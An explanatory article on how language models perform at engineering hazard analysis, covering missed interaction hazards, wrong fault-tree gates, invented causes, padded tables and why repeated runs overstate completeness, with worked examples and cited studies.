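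That second increase fits the idea that ChatGPT had trouble following effects from one part to another, but it doesn't prove it. The more complex heaters also involved different physics and different questions, such as questions about an inflow valve, which only some heaters have. A cleaner test would keep the parts the same and add only connections. Qi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they varied the "semantic complexity" of ChatGPT's input. But semantic complexity is a property of the prompt's text, and a system can gain connections without its description becoming much harder to read.

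ChatGPT's task in the experiment was also easier than finding interaction hazards from scratch. Diemert and Weber chose the command, the timing and the dangerous event, and ChatGPT only had to judge whether they were connected. A model asked to list hazards must also come up with the combination. The researchers acknowledge that even the most complex heater was remarkably simple compared with real systems.

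Models newer than the January 2023 version of ChatGPT still have trouble with links of this kind. The nine recent models that Wu and colleagues tested scored no higher than 0.200 out of 1 for matching the engineers' causal chain and driving situation, although the best score for identifying the people at risk was 1.000. The low scores may be partly due to details, such as the downhill slope, that the models may not have been given.

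### A correct answer with a false reason

Diemert and Weber print in full one of ChatGPT's replies about the most complex heater. They had asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 °C. ChatGPT correctly answered no. The incoming water is never hotter than 60 °C, so adding it cannot heat the tank to 90 °C. But ChatGPT also said that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water.

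A short calculation shows why that is wrong. Assume that the water in the tank is well mixed, that no heat escapes, and that the heater runs all the time at power P. Water enters and leaves at the same rate. Once the temperature has settled, all of the heater's power goes into warming the water that passes through. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes a fixed amount of energy, c, which is about 4.19 kilojoules. So the power equals the energy that the water gains each second:

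P = flow × c × (T_out − T_in)

Rearranging gives the temperature of the outgoing water:

T_out = T_in + P / (flow × c)

For a given heater power, the water's temperature rise is inversely proportional to its flow. With a 15 kW heater and water entering at 20 °C, a flow of 0.1 kg/s raises the temperature by about 36 °C, to 56 °C. Halving the flow doubles the rise, and the water leaves at about 92 °C, above the 90 °C limit.

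The temperature of the incoming water matters too. The table applies the same formula to three temperatures within the range Diemert and Weber describe. The heater's power and the flow rates are invented.

| Incoming water | Outgoing water at 0.1 kg/s | Outgoing water at 0.05 kg/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 41 °C | 77 °C |
| 20 °C | 56 °C | 92 °C |
| 60 °C | 96 °C | Boils |

Halving the flow is safe when the supply is at 5 °C but dangerous when it is at 20 °C. Full flow is safe at 20 °C but dangerous at 60 °C. An entry about only the valve or only the supply therefore isn't enough to identify when the water will scald someone. A useful entry has to include both, along with the fact that the heater stays on.

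Now suppose the analyst asks whether the outgoing water could exceed 90 °C if the controller partly closed the inflow valve with the heater still on. If ChatGPT relied on the same false premise, it would again answer no, this time incorrectly, and the analyst would leave a real hazard off the list. This example is hypothetical. Diemert and Weber do not report a case in which this premise hid a hazard.

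In a well-designed heater, the thermometer should register the rise in temperature and the controller should turn the heater off. Leveson and Thomas still advise against dropping an unsafe control action because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. In the care home, the water overheats even though the thermometer and controller both work.

Timing also belongs in the entry. If the tank held 100 kg of water at 56 °C and the flow of 20 °C water halved, the tank would take about an hour and 40 minutes to reach 90 °C. If both valves closed instead, the formula above would no longer apply, because nothing would be flowing. The water would warm by about 2 °C a minute and reach 90 °C in 16 minutes. Staff who check the tank every hour would probably catch the first case but could easily miss the second.

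The reply also shows a problem with grading models on their final answers. A grader who checked only the "no" would have given ChatGPT full marks. Diemert and Weber caught the false premise because they coded every word, including the reasons. They found even wrong reasons valuable, because reading them prompted critical thinking and sometimes led to new insights. That benefit depends on a reader who knows enough about water heaters to dispute them.

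### Systems methods without systems thinking

STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) should both help a model find interaction hazards. STPA starts from how the parts of a system control one another, while FRAM describes a system by its functions and traces how everyday variation in one affects others. Kaya and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both kinds of analysis on their own. Neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its output from earlier prompts.

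The second failure could help explain the first, because each step of an STPA builds on the one before. If a model doesn't use its control structure (the map of which controllers command what) when it looks for unsafe control actions, it loses its record of what acts on what. It can still fill in a table with STPA headings, but the entries may be little more than a list of parts.

Kaya and colleagues' findings apply to stand-alone use. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, explored interactive use, in which people worked through FRAM examples by prompting the chatbots. A person working this way can notice when a model has dropped an earlier result and bring it back.

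How much of the system fits into each prompt may also matter. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) assessed ChatGPT-4 on STPA by supplying one control action per prompt, and found about half of the outputs correct. The summary doesn't separate unsafe control actions from other outputs. It also describes Diemert and Weber's results as less than half correct, although about 73% of the words in that study were correct and less than half were both correct and useful. The "about half" figure for ChatGPT-4 may likewise count only outputs that were both correct and useful.

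Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that supplying one control action at a time kept the model from analyzing the system as a whole. This is plausible, since a model can't connect a brake command to another controller that isn't in the prompt. They instead gave GPT-4o an image of the full control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with the losses, hazards and some example entries, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions at once. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect.

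The diagram may have helped, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The brake system also comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which lists unsafe control actions for it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen that material in training.

Their second result was higher still, with annotators rating 49 of GPT-4o's 50 loss scenarios for the same diagram correct and useful. This 98% success rate is weak evidence that GPT-4o can find interaction hazards. The paper prints the first five scenarios, and in each of them one thing goes wrong and causes a hazard, as in "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity". None of the five names a second element or explains how two parts combine to cause harm, and none mentions the brakes, although the diagram showed a braking system. One concerns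 a satellite, because the prompt included the handbook's example hazards for other systems. In all, 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed such hazards, and the annotators rated all 22 correct and useful.

The unsafe control actions are better in this respect, probably because the prompt required each one to include a context. For example, "Autobrake Controller provides Brake command during takeoff roll" specifies which command is dangerous and when. But in another entry, the brake control unit fails to engage the autobrake "when required", which doesn't specify a condition.

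The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a blank slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a command that appears in the control structure. But the model also generates that structure, and any command missing from it gets no slot.

Each slot also covers only one command. Twenty commands with four types of unsafe action each produce 80 slots, but they form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of unsafe actions, for a total of 3,040. A hazard that requires two commands can still make the list if the model mentions one command in the context of the other. One of the tool's written principles concerns interaction hazards and may prompt the model to do this.

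### Counting the links

A reviewer can roughly judge whether a list covers interactions by counting the entries that name two elements and the condition that links them. An element can be a component, software, a person or something in the surroundings. The condition is something an engineer could set up in a test, such as "during takeoff" or "when the inflow has halved".

| Entry | Two elements | Linking condition |
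|---|---|---|
| The heater fails and the water overheats. | No | No |
| A controller fault may affect the heater. | Yes | No |
| The controller keeps the heater on, scalding a resident. | Yes | No |
| The heater stays at full power after the inflow valve has halved the flow of 20 °C water. | Yes | Yes |

The third entry is the easiest to miscount because it sounds specific. It gives the result of the controller's action but not the circumstances that make the action dangerous, and the controller is supposed to keep the heater on when the water is cold. Leveson and Thomas list this omission among the common mistakes in STPA. In their example of a faulty entry, the automatic brake controller gives the brake command "resulting in a collision", with no mention of takeoff.

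A long list may cover only a few of the connections between components. Twenty entries might all concern the controller and the heater. A reviewer who has a system diagram can mark each arrow that at least one entry uses, then check whether the unmarked arrows point to missing hazards. Some interactions, like the one on the ferries, have no arrow. To find these, the reviewer can ask what else shares the same space, power supply, water or staff.

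Reviewers should also check whether each safeguard in the table depends on something that the hazard disables. In 2013 two lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on aircraft within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated that battery cells would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft's smoke removal system worked by opening valves, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not open. A table could have listed "battery releases smoke" beside "smoke removal system" and looked complete without showing this dependency.

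The right share of interaction entries depends on the system. An electric kettle has few interactions, and single-component failures belong on any list. But if a system has a feedback loop, several controllers or people who override the automation, and none of the thirty entries on its hazard list passes the test, the list has almost certainly missed something. A high count of interaction entries doesn't prove that a list is good, because a model can name two real components and connect them wrongly. For example, an entry stating that closing the inflow valve cools the outgoing water while the heater is on would pass the test, even though the formula for the outgoing temperature shows that the water gets hotter.

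## Causes that are invented or attached to the wrong hazard

The entry about the inflow valve gets the physics backwards. Other wrong causes fail differently, and each kind takes different evidence to expose.

### Kinds of wrong cause

Some causes involve a component that the design lacks. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to model how a system with three redundant components could fail. On one attempt, Copilot returned a model with four components.

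Other entries attach a real fault to the wrong hazard. In the wheel-brake analysis by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, GPT-4o linked the control unit's failure to engage the autobrake with the hazard of aircraft flying too close together. The autobrake slows the aircraft on the ground, so the fault belongs under "leaves the runway", a hazard the researchers had included in the prompt.

A list can also reverse cause and effect. The relief valve on a hot-water tank opens because the pressure has risen. If a list gives the open valve as the cause of the high pressure, an engineer who believes it might plug the valve. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, describe two versions of this error in software diagnosis. In one, the model's explanation contradicts the order of events. In the other, the model identifies the component that reported a symptom as the source,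 instead of the component that produced it.

Sometimes a list names real causes but combines them wrongly, for example by requiring two failures to coincide when either would be enough to cause the hazard. Some causes also have no traceable source. "The mixing valve jams after two years because of hard water" may be true of the care home, but if the model was given no valve specification, maintenance record or water test, nobody can tell where the two-year figure came from.

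Wrong links may arise partly because models readily connect things. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the *STPA Handbook* belonged together. GPT-4o found every link in the handbook and, by the paper's percentages, added nine more. The researchers argue that some of the extra links are correct and the handbook is incomplete. For example, the handbook doesn't link needless radiation exposure of a nonpatient to physical injury of a patient or nonpatient, and it probably should. But in the military aviation example, GPT-4o appears from the percentages to have linked all 21 pairs. Always answering "yes" would have given the same 90% accuracy, so that score can't show whether GPT-4o would reject a wrong link.

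### The cabin-air packs

The most detailed account of wrong logic comes from an experiment with fault trees. A fault tree starts from one failure of the whole system and branches down to its causes. Where several causes meet, an AND gate means all of them must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, wrote standing instructions for a customised GPT-4 called FLAGPT. They gave it short descriptions of four systems: gas leak response, tank overfill protection, aircraft wheel brakes and aircraft cabin air supply. They analysed each system 15 to 20 times. A typical analysis took 5 to 10 attempts at correction, after which it might still contain errors but was good enough for a person to finish by hand.

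The corrections had to be specific. For the tank, the researchers asked FLAGPT to expand on why a relay stayed energised and asked about a particular switch, but neither prompt changed the analysis. FLAGPT revised the tree only after several more attempts, when the researchers named two events and suggested joining them with an AND gate. The revised tree left out the push button, which had appeared in the earlier one.

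FLAGPT had the most trouble with the cabin air supply, which includes two air-conditioning packs. According to the system's description, both packs must work to maintain the cabin air. FLAGPT described this dependence correctly in prose but joined the two pack failures with an AND gate, which means that the supply would fail only if both packs failed. When asked to check its answer, FLAGPT corrected a different gate but not this one, which it did correct when explicitly directed to. The researchers then had GPT-4 write several similar descriptions, and FLAGPT got all of them wrong.

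Here the model gave a correct reason but a wrong answer, the reverse of Diemert and Weber's water heater example. A reviewer who read the prose and skimmed the diagram would therefore probably have approved both.

### What the wrong gate does to the numbers

Suppose that each pack has a probability p = 0.01 of failing on a given flight, and that the failures are independent. The two gates give:

AND (both fail): p² = 0.0001

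OR (at least one fails): 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 0.0199

The cabin needs both packs, so there is trouble if either fails, which happens on about one flight in 50. The AND gate in FLAGPT's tree gives one flight in 10,000, understating the risk by a factor of 199.

Dividing the second formula by the first gives the factor by which the tree understates the risk, 2/p − 1. This factor is 19 at p = 0.1 and 1,999 at p = 0.001. The error therefore grows as components become more reliable, and safety-critical components are usually reliable. These figures assume that the packs fail independently. If a tenth of each pack's failures came from a shared cause that stopped both packs, the factor at p = 0.01 would drop from 199 to about 17.

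FLAGPT made the opposite mistake with the gas-leak system, always joining the failures of its two sensors with OR when AND was correct. Clegg (2024) points out in *Part three* of a blog series on the work that a wrong AND creates false belief in redundancy, while a wrong OR makes the system look less robust than its design. A wrong OR may lead engineers to buy an unnecessary third sensor, but a wrong AND can leave an aircraft without a backup that everybody thinks it has.

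Rychkov and colleagues at the French electricity company EDF found similar errors with their three-component system, which needs two working components. Copilot's first tree left out one of the three pairs of failures that would stop the system. After they reworded the request, Copilot returned a tree in which all three components had to fail. The table applies the same invented failure probability of 0.01 to these trees and to FLAGPT's.

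| System | What makes it fail | What the tree requires | Correct probability | Probability from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two packs, both needed | Either pack | Both packs | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two gas sensors, one needed | Both sensors | Either sensor | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Components A, B and C, two needed | Any two | A and B, or A and C | 0.000298 | 0.000199 |
| Components A, B and C, two needed | Any two | All three | 0.000298 | 0.000001 |

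Omitting the pair changes the probability by a factor of only 1.5, but it hides a route to failure. A reader of that tree would not ask what could disable B and C together, such as the failure of a shared power supply.

Copilot could not reliably find the error either. When Rychkov and colleagues prompted it to review the tree with the missing pair, it replied that the tree matched the description. After they changed "two out of three components" to "any two out of three components", Copilot found the missing pair and supplied the correct tree. According to a footnote in the paper, newer models later got all the examples right on the first attempt.

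### From how it works to how it fails

Engineers usually describe how a system works. To turn that description into a fault tree, which shows how the system fails, the analyst has to invert the logic, as Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*. If a flow path works only when every component in it works, it fails when any one fails, so "and" in the description becomes OR in the tree. If one of two redundant trains is enough, the function fails only when both fail, so "or" becomes AND.

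Clegg and colleagues suspect that the word "both" misled GPT-4. The model may have copied the word from the description into the tree without inverting it. That would explain why the prose was correct, since it describes success and needs no inversion.

A two-out-of-three system is a poor test for this mistake because the pairs that keep it running (A and B, A and C, B and C) are the same pairs that stop it when they fail. A model can therefore forget to invert the logic and still draw the correct tree. When Copilot explained its corrected tree, it did treat the pairs as working components. The tree's event names, such as "Component_A", didn't show whether the component was working or broken. A system that needs both of its parts would be a better test for inversion errors.

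### The case for a fast, flawed draft

Despite these errors, Clegg and colleagues think the drafts are useful. Drawing a fault tree by hand is slow, while FLAGPT produces one almost at once, and the picture helps the analyst see where the logic is wrong. Most users in their research group preferred to save time and make some corrections by hand rather than do the whole job themselves. Clegg's *Part three* estimates that a person would do the job better but take three to seven times as long.

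The researchers found that correcting FLAGPT worked well "provided you were confident in your own assessment of the system", and they think somebody with no prior knowledge of the design would find its analysis hard to trust. This condition narrows the benefit considerably. The cabin-air example was an exercise for master's students, and the researchers knew the answer. An engineer analysing a new design has no known answer to check against, and each of the 5 to 10 corrections depends on noticing that something is wrong. The paper also reports no timed comparison, so the time saving is an estimate by people who were good at spotting the errors. Clegg (2024), in *Part two*, shows a first answer with errors in almost every part.

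Shentu and Trapp (2025), using a car's lane-keeping system as their example, propose keeping the analyst in charge of the fault tree and using the model only to suggest further sub-causes. The analyst can then set the gates. The model may still invent a sub-cause, but the analyst can accept or refuse each suggestion without changing the rest of the tree.

### Tuning the prompts of HAZOP.AI

Better prompts reduce invented causes, but one product team found that prompting could not eliminate them. In *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, an article for the magazine *The Chemical Engineer*, Jamieson describes HAZOP.AI, a tool that the consultancy Salus Technical built in five days in 2023. The user typed in the equipment, operating conditions, chemicals and location for one section of a plant, and the tool returned relevant past incidents, questions for the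 HAZOP team and a partly filled worksheet.

Salus instructed the model to use only the user's input and a database of past HAZOPs, incidents and good practice. It also split the work into small prompts, such as listing the equipment or finding the causes of each past incident, with a separate accuracy check on the results. Quality improved greatly over the week. But however carefully the team tuned the prompts, the model sometimes produced failure modes that were not credible, or conclusions it could not have drawn from the information supplied. A failure mode is not credible if the equipment rules it out. For example, a pump that delivers at most 5 bar cannot burst a pipe built for 50 bar.

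Jamieson calls the remaining errors minor and gives no count, so the trial is evidence that errors persisted but not of how often they occurred. This evidence carries some weight because Jamieson founded the company and had an incentive to present the tool favorably.

In a later podcast, Chemical Processing's *Can an AI Copilot Streamline HAZOPs?* (2025), Jamieson described the last 5% of accuracy as incredibly difficult to reach. By then the team was splitting what looked like one task into 20 small steps. Jamieson worried most about combinations of equipment that were new to the model, and had come to doubt the idea of pre-filling worksheets. Salus instead built a tool for offshore wells that prompts engineers with questions about things they may have left out, such as whether a well contains hydrogen sulphide. A poor question wastes a minute of their time but can't add a false cause to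 the worksheet.

### Counting invented causes

The available counts from hazard analyses don't separate invented causes from other errors. Raeisdanaei and colleagues classed 5 of GPT-4o's 50 unsafe control actions as incorrect, meaning that they were unrelated to the system or its surroundings or that the model made them up. A nonexistent component should fit this definition, but the definition doesn't mention real faults listed under the wrong hazard. Lee and colleagues found low validity rates for HAZOP scenarios, but a scenario can be invalid for reasons other than an invented cause.

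Software diagnosis allows a cleaner measurement because the researchers know what broke. In 48,000 runs, Riddell and colleagues tested six open models on faults in two cloud applications. A model received the alerts from a single fault and had access to a map of which parts depend on which. It gave its three best guesses, each with a location, a type of fault and the path along which the fault spread. On the smaller application, the best model had the right location and type among its three guesses in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing. On the larger one, the best result was 9%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

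The researchers counted a path as valid if every step followed a real connection on the map. The table shows results for two of the models on the smaller application, when the models had to look up the map themselves.

| Model | Right fault among three guesses | Valid path among three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 29% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 31% | 73% |

The two models were almost equally good at naming the fault, but nearly all of Qwen's paths included connections that don't exist. Qwen explored the map in only 23% of its runs on this version of the task, while most of the other models almost always did. When the researchers put the whole map in the prompt, Qwen's share of valid paths rose to 24%.

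Llama had the opposite problem. In at least 42% of cases (73% minus 31%), it gave a path along real connections, but none of its guesses was the right fault. A hazard list can likewise include a cause that fits the drawing but is wrong. The percentages shouldn't be applied to hazard analysis, because these models are fairly small and explaining a fault that has happened differs from predicting one that hasn't.

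### The safeguard in the wrong place

A wrong cause does the most harm when it replaces the real one. The hazard is real and the row looks complete, but the safeguard protects against the wrong cause.

Suppose the care home's list gives a faulty thermometer as the cause of the scalding water. The home fits a second thermometer and a controller that switches the heater off if either one reads too high. Because both thermometers are in the outlet pipe, both read low overnight and the heater stays on. The water is as hot as before, even though the home has paid for a safeguard and recorded it in the hazard log.

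Wrong logic also misdirects safeguards. An airline that believes one air-conditioning pack is enough might let an aircraft fly with the other out of order. A fault listed under the wrong hazard goes to the wrong people. If an autobrake fault is listed under loss of separation between aircraft in flight, the engineers working on separation can do little about it, and those working on runway overruns may never see it.

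### Tracing a cause to evidence

A reviewer can check a cause by tracing it to a drawing, a requirement or an incident record. Most entries contain several claims (the care-home entry has four), so the first step is to separate them.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The thermometer is in the outlet pipe, a metre from the tank. | The piping drawing, or a look at the pipe |
| Nobody runs a tap overnight. | Water-meter readings, or the night staff |
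| The controller treats the reading as the tank's temperature. | The controller's specification |
| The heater stays on while the pipe cools. | A record of a past incident, or one night's test with a second thermometer |

The fourth claim also settles the direction of cause and effect, since a timestamped record shows whether the pipe cooled before the tank overheated. If a fault may be listed under the wrong hazard, the reviewer can check when the component operates. For example, an autobrake that works only on the ground can't bring two aircraft too close together in the air.

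The evidence has to come from outside the model. The system that Kim and colleagues are developing at Idaho National Laboratory has a chat window where analysts can ask where a component appears in the files from earlier steps, which helps them find where an error was introduced. But the model helps to produce those files, so if it invented a pump at the first step, the trace will only lead back to that invention, and the reviewer will still have to check the original drawing.

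Kim and colleagues also limit invention by having the model choose failure modes from a fixed list based on existing fault trees, such as "fail to start" and "fail to run" for a pump. This keeps the model from making up a new way for a pump to fail, but it also keeps the model from recording a real one that the list lacks, unless an analyst adds it by hand.

Tracing components to a drawing won't reveal a wrong gate, because both air-conditioning packs are on the drawing. To detect this kind of error, Kim and colleagues compare minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to bring the system down. The correct tree for the packs has two, {C} and {D}, while FLAGPT's has one, {C, D}. Because none match, FLAGPT's tree scores zero, even though the two trees name the same components and would score as similar on a measure of textual similarity. Kim and colleagues have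 not yet reported results from the method, which needs an expert's tree for comparison.

Without an expert's tree, a reviewer can check each combination by asking whether the system fails when exactly these parts fail, and whether repairing any one of them restores it. The system does fail when C and D fail. But the cabin is required to have both packs running, and repairing D leaves it with only one, so {C, D} isn't minimal and the gate is wrong.

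Some true causes will have no evidence yet. No drawing of the rental cars would have shown the ferry, and a new design has no incident records. A reviewer who finds nothing to support a cause should mark it as an assumption and assign someone to test it. Deleting it could remove a real cause, and later readers could mistake it for an established cause if it were left unmarked.

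## The same hazard repeated under different categories

Many rows in a hazard list can describe the same hazard, so the list can cover far fewer hazards than it has rows, even if its causes pass every check.

### Filling every cell

HAZOP and STPA both build their tables by crossing two lists, so ten parts and six guide words make 60 cells. The cells are meant to prompt thought. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies a method related to HAZOP to a breast-screening robot, notes that the result depends on how creatively the analysts use the guide words. HAZOP teams question every part of the process but, according to ASEMS Online, follow up only the credible deviations.

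Language models are good at working through a grid of hazard categories. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at following a checklist of six ways a control action can go wrong. This helps when each cell holds a different problem, but a model can always fill a cell by repeating the hazard from the row above in new words.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the hazard-analysis tool itself. The tool created 156 slots, enough for 39 commands with four types of unsafe action each, and the model marked none of them as not applicable. Some probably should have stayed empty, since a one-off action such as distributing a report, unlike braking, can't be held for the wrong duration. The 156 entries led to 15 hazards, or about ten per hazard.

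Other models did leave slots empty. On three conventional systems, GPT-4o produced about 45 slots per system and seems to have marked ten of them as not applicable, judging by the number of safety constraints that followed. Claude Sonnet 4 produced about 183 and marked about five. Every command gets four slots, so the fourfold difference in length mostly reflects how finely each model divided up the commands, not how many hazards it found.

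Repetition also occurs without a grid. In the same study's lists of losses from a car's automatic emergency brake, Llama 3.3 covered all deaths and injuries from collisions in one entry. Claude Sonnet 4 used four, separating serious from minor injuries and people inside the car from people outside it.

### Sixty rows, 14 hazards

Suppose that a model applies six guide words (no, more, less, reverse, early and late) to the ten parts of the care home's hot-water system. It fills all 60 cells, including these:

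| Part | Guide word | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | More | The heater supplies too much heat and the water scalds a resident. |
| Thermometer | Less | The thermometer reads low, the heater stays on and the water scalds a resident. |
| Controller | Late | The controller switches the heater off late and the water scalds a resident. |
| Outlet pipe | More | The water in the pipe is too hot and scalds a resident. |
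| Tap | More | The tap delivers water that is too hot, scalding a resident. |

All five rows describe one hazard, water leaving the tap hot enough to scald. Suppose 18 of the 60 rows describe this hazard. Another 11 describe a tank cool enough for legionella bacteria to grow, nine describe a lack of hot water for washing, and six describe excessive pressure in the tank. The remaining 16 rows cover ten more hazards, such as a leak that makes the floor slippery. The list therefore has 14 distinct hazards. Its distinct share, the number of distinct hazards divided by the number of rows, is 14/60, or 0.23.

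A low distinct share isn't always a fault, because one hazard can have several causes that need separate safeguards. The home can fit a better thermometer if the current one reads low, but it needs a cut-out that works without the controller if the controller's switch sticks, so both of those rows should stay. The rows for the outlet pipe and the tap give no cause and only list the same hot water further along.

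A reviewer can identify padding by checking whether the safeguard for one row would also deal with another. If it would, the rows can merge. If this reduces the 18 scalding rows to five, the list has 13 rows of padding on that hazard alone. An FMEA with the same distinct share of 0.23 would have no padding if every row had a different cause and safeguard.

Merging can also join hazards that need different fixes. "The thermometer is faulty" and "the thermometer is in the outlet pipe" both mean that the controller receives a low reading, and software that groups similar sentences might well combine them. But replacing a faulty thermometer doesn't correct its position, so the merged row could omit the hazard that the care home actually has.

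The count of distinct hazards depends heavily on the matching rule. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared the hazards that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listed for the same system. It found that 19.6% of the hazards matched when a match required enough shared words, and 70.7% matched when the researchers compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The researchers treat 70.7% as an upper bound. "Water leaves the tap too hot" and "outlet temperature exceeds the scald limit" share no important words, so a rule based on words would count them as two hazards.

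### When a second run seems to confirm the first

An analyst who doubts a list may ask the model for another. If each list has 30 hazards and 27 appear in both, the first list seems nearly complete.

Capture-recapture, a method for counting animals, quantifies this impression. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch. They applied it to 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects in any of them.

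For hazards, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers found in the two runs, m the number found in both, and N the unknown total. If the runs are independent, the second run should find the same share of the first run's hazards as it finds of all hazards, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. Rearranging gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 30 / 27 ≈ 33

The two runs together contain 30 + 30 − 27 = 33 hazards. By this estimate, they have found everything.

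Suppose the system really has 80 hazards. The combined list covers 33 of them, or 41%. Two independent runs that each found 30 of the 80 would share only about 11, and the formula would give roughly the right total. The actual runs share 27 because they are not independent. They come from the same model, with the same prompt, training data and bias towards typical answers, so a hazard that turns up in one run is likely to turn up in the other.

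Simple assumptions reproduce these numbers. Suppose the language model can produce only 33 hazards for such a system and includes each in 90% of runs. A typical run then has 33 × 0.9 ≈ 30 hazards, and two runs share 33 × 0.9² ≈ 27. The estimate correctly gives the 33 hazards the model can produce, but it would still be 33 if the system had 80 hazards or 800.

More generally, if each hazard has its own chance of appearing, and that chance is the same in both runs, the estimate is approximately:

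estimated N ≈ true N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of those chances divided by their mean. If all hazards are equally easy to find, c is zero and the estimate is right. Otherwise it is too low. In the example, c² is about 1.4, which brings 80 down to 33.

More elaborate versions allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models in which some bugs are harder to find than others, or some testers are better at finding them. But these models still rely on what the testers found, so they cannot count a hazard that has no chance of appearing. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related technique to estimate how many distinct answers a language model could generate beyond those it has already given, which suits the technique better.

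The matching rule also changes the estimate of the total number of hazards, even when the lists stay the same. If two models each list 30 hazards and 19.6% match, they share about six and the estimate is 150. If 70.7% match, they share about 21 and the estimate is 43.

Agreement between runs is better evidence that an entry is real than that a list is complete. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models searched the same code for security flaws five times. Of the 158 known flaws they found, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of their other reports. The known flaws came from Snyk's own commercial scanner, though, so some of the other reports may also have been real.

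Stable answers can still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from experimental data. Repeated runs returned identical lists in its stability test, but with one prompt Claude's list shared no genes with the reference analysis. Some repetition also comes from the model's settings. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on each of three systems, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, and got the same number of unsafe control actions every time. A rerun under those conditions tests little more than whether the software is deterministic.

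### How alike are the models?

Using a second model may add little more variety than running the first one again, though most of the research concerns general tasks rather than hazard analysis. *Artificial Hivemind* also compared the embeddings of its models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's repeated answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

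For their stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same request that express clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the low end of the range of similarity between models is about what different ideas would produce. The original study's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs. Neither study includes a comparison with human answers, and people also describe time as a river.

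Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking for something original that avoids clichés. The answers became more varied by the embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Asking a model for "creative" hazards may also change the wording more than the hazards.

Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner measure because the right answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

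| Test results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Comparing them with random choice probably exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. The trend with accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that two strong models may check each other less well than two weak ones. However, models that choose the same wrong answers don't necessarily leave out the same hazards.

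There is little evidence from work closer to hazard analysis. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested several models on sorting threats to a mobile network into standard categories. Every model, under every style of prompt, put one threat in the wrong category. The 70.7% match between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini concerns hazards, but both models come from OpenAI and analysed only one system.

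*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also prints the losses that models from four companies listed for three systems. The lists all share a core of injury, property damage, pollution, cost and trouble with regulators. For the emergency brake, however, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all included harm from braking when the car shouldn't, such as being hit from behind, while Llama did not. An engineer who had only Llama's list would have found this missing harm in any of the others.

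### What pooling can add

Larger studies of related tasks support pooling. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) used four older models to write security requirements for a car factory's logistics system. The 24 runs together produced all 72 requirements that experts judged valid, while a single configuration produced fewer than half of them on average.

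The pool also contained 111 invalid requirements, so a reviewer would reject about three for every two kept. When the requirements were ranked by how many runs produced them, about 38 of the top 40 were valid, but these were only just over half of the 72 valid requirements. Many of the rest came from a single run and ranked at the bottom among the invalid ones. A score that gives extra weight to finding every valid requirement was highest when the whole list was read. Voting is therefore a reasonable way to set the reading order, but a poor basis for deleting requirements.

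The 72 valid requirements came from the model runs and from human analysts who followed the same templates. The models' pooled output included everything the analysts found, which is a good result. But a requirement that both missed would not be among the 72, so finding all 72 doesn't show that the list was complete.

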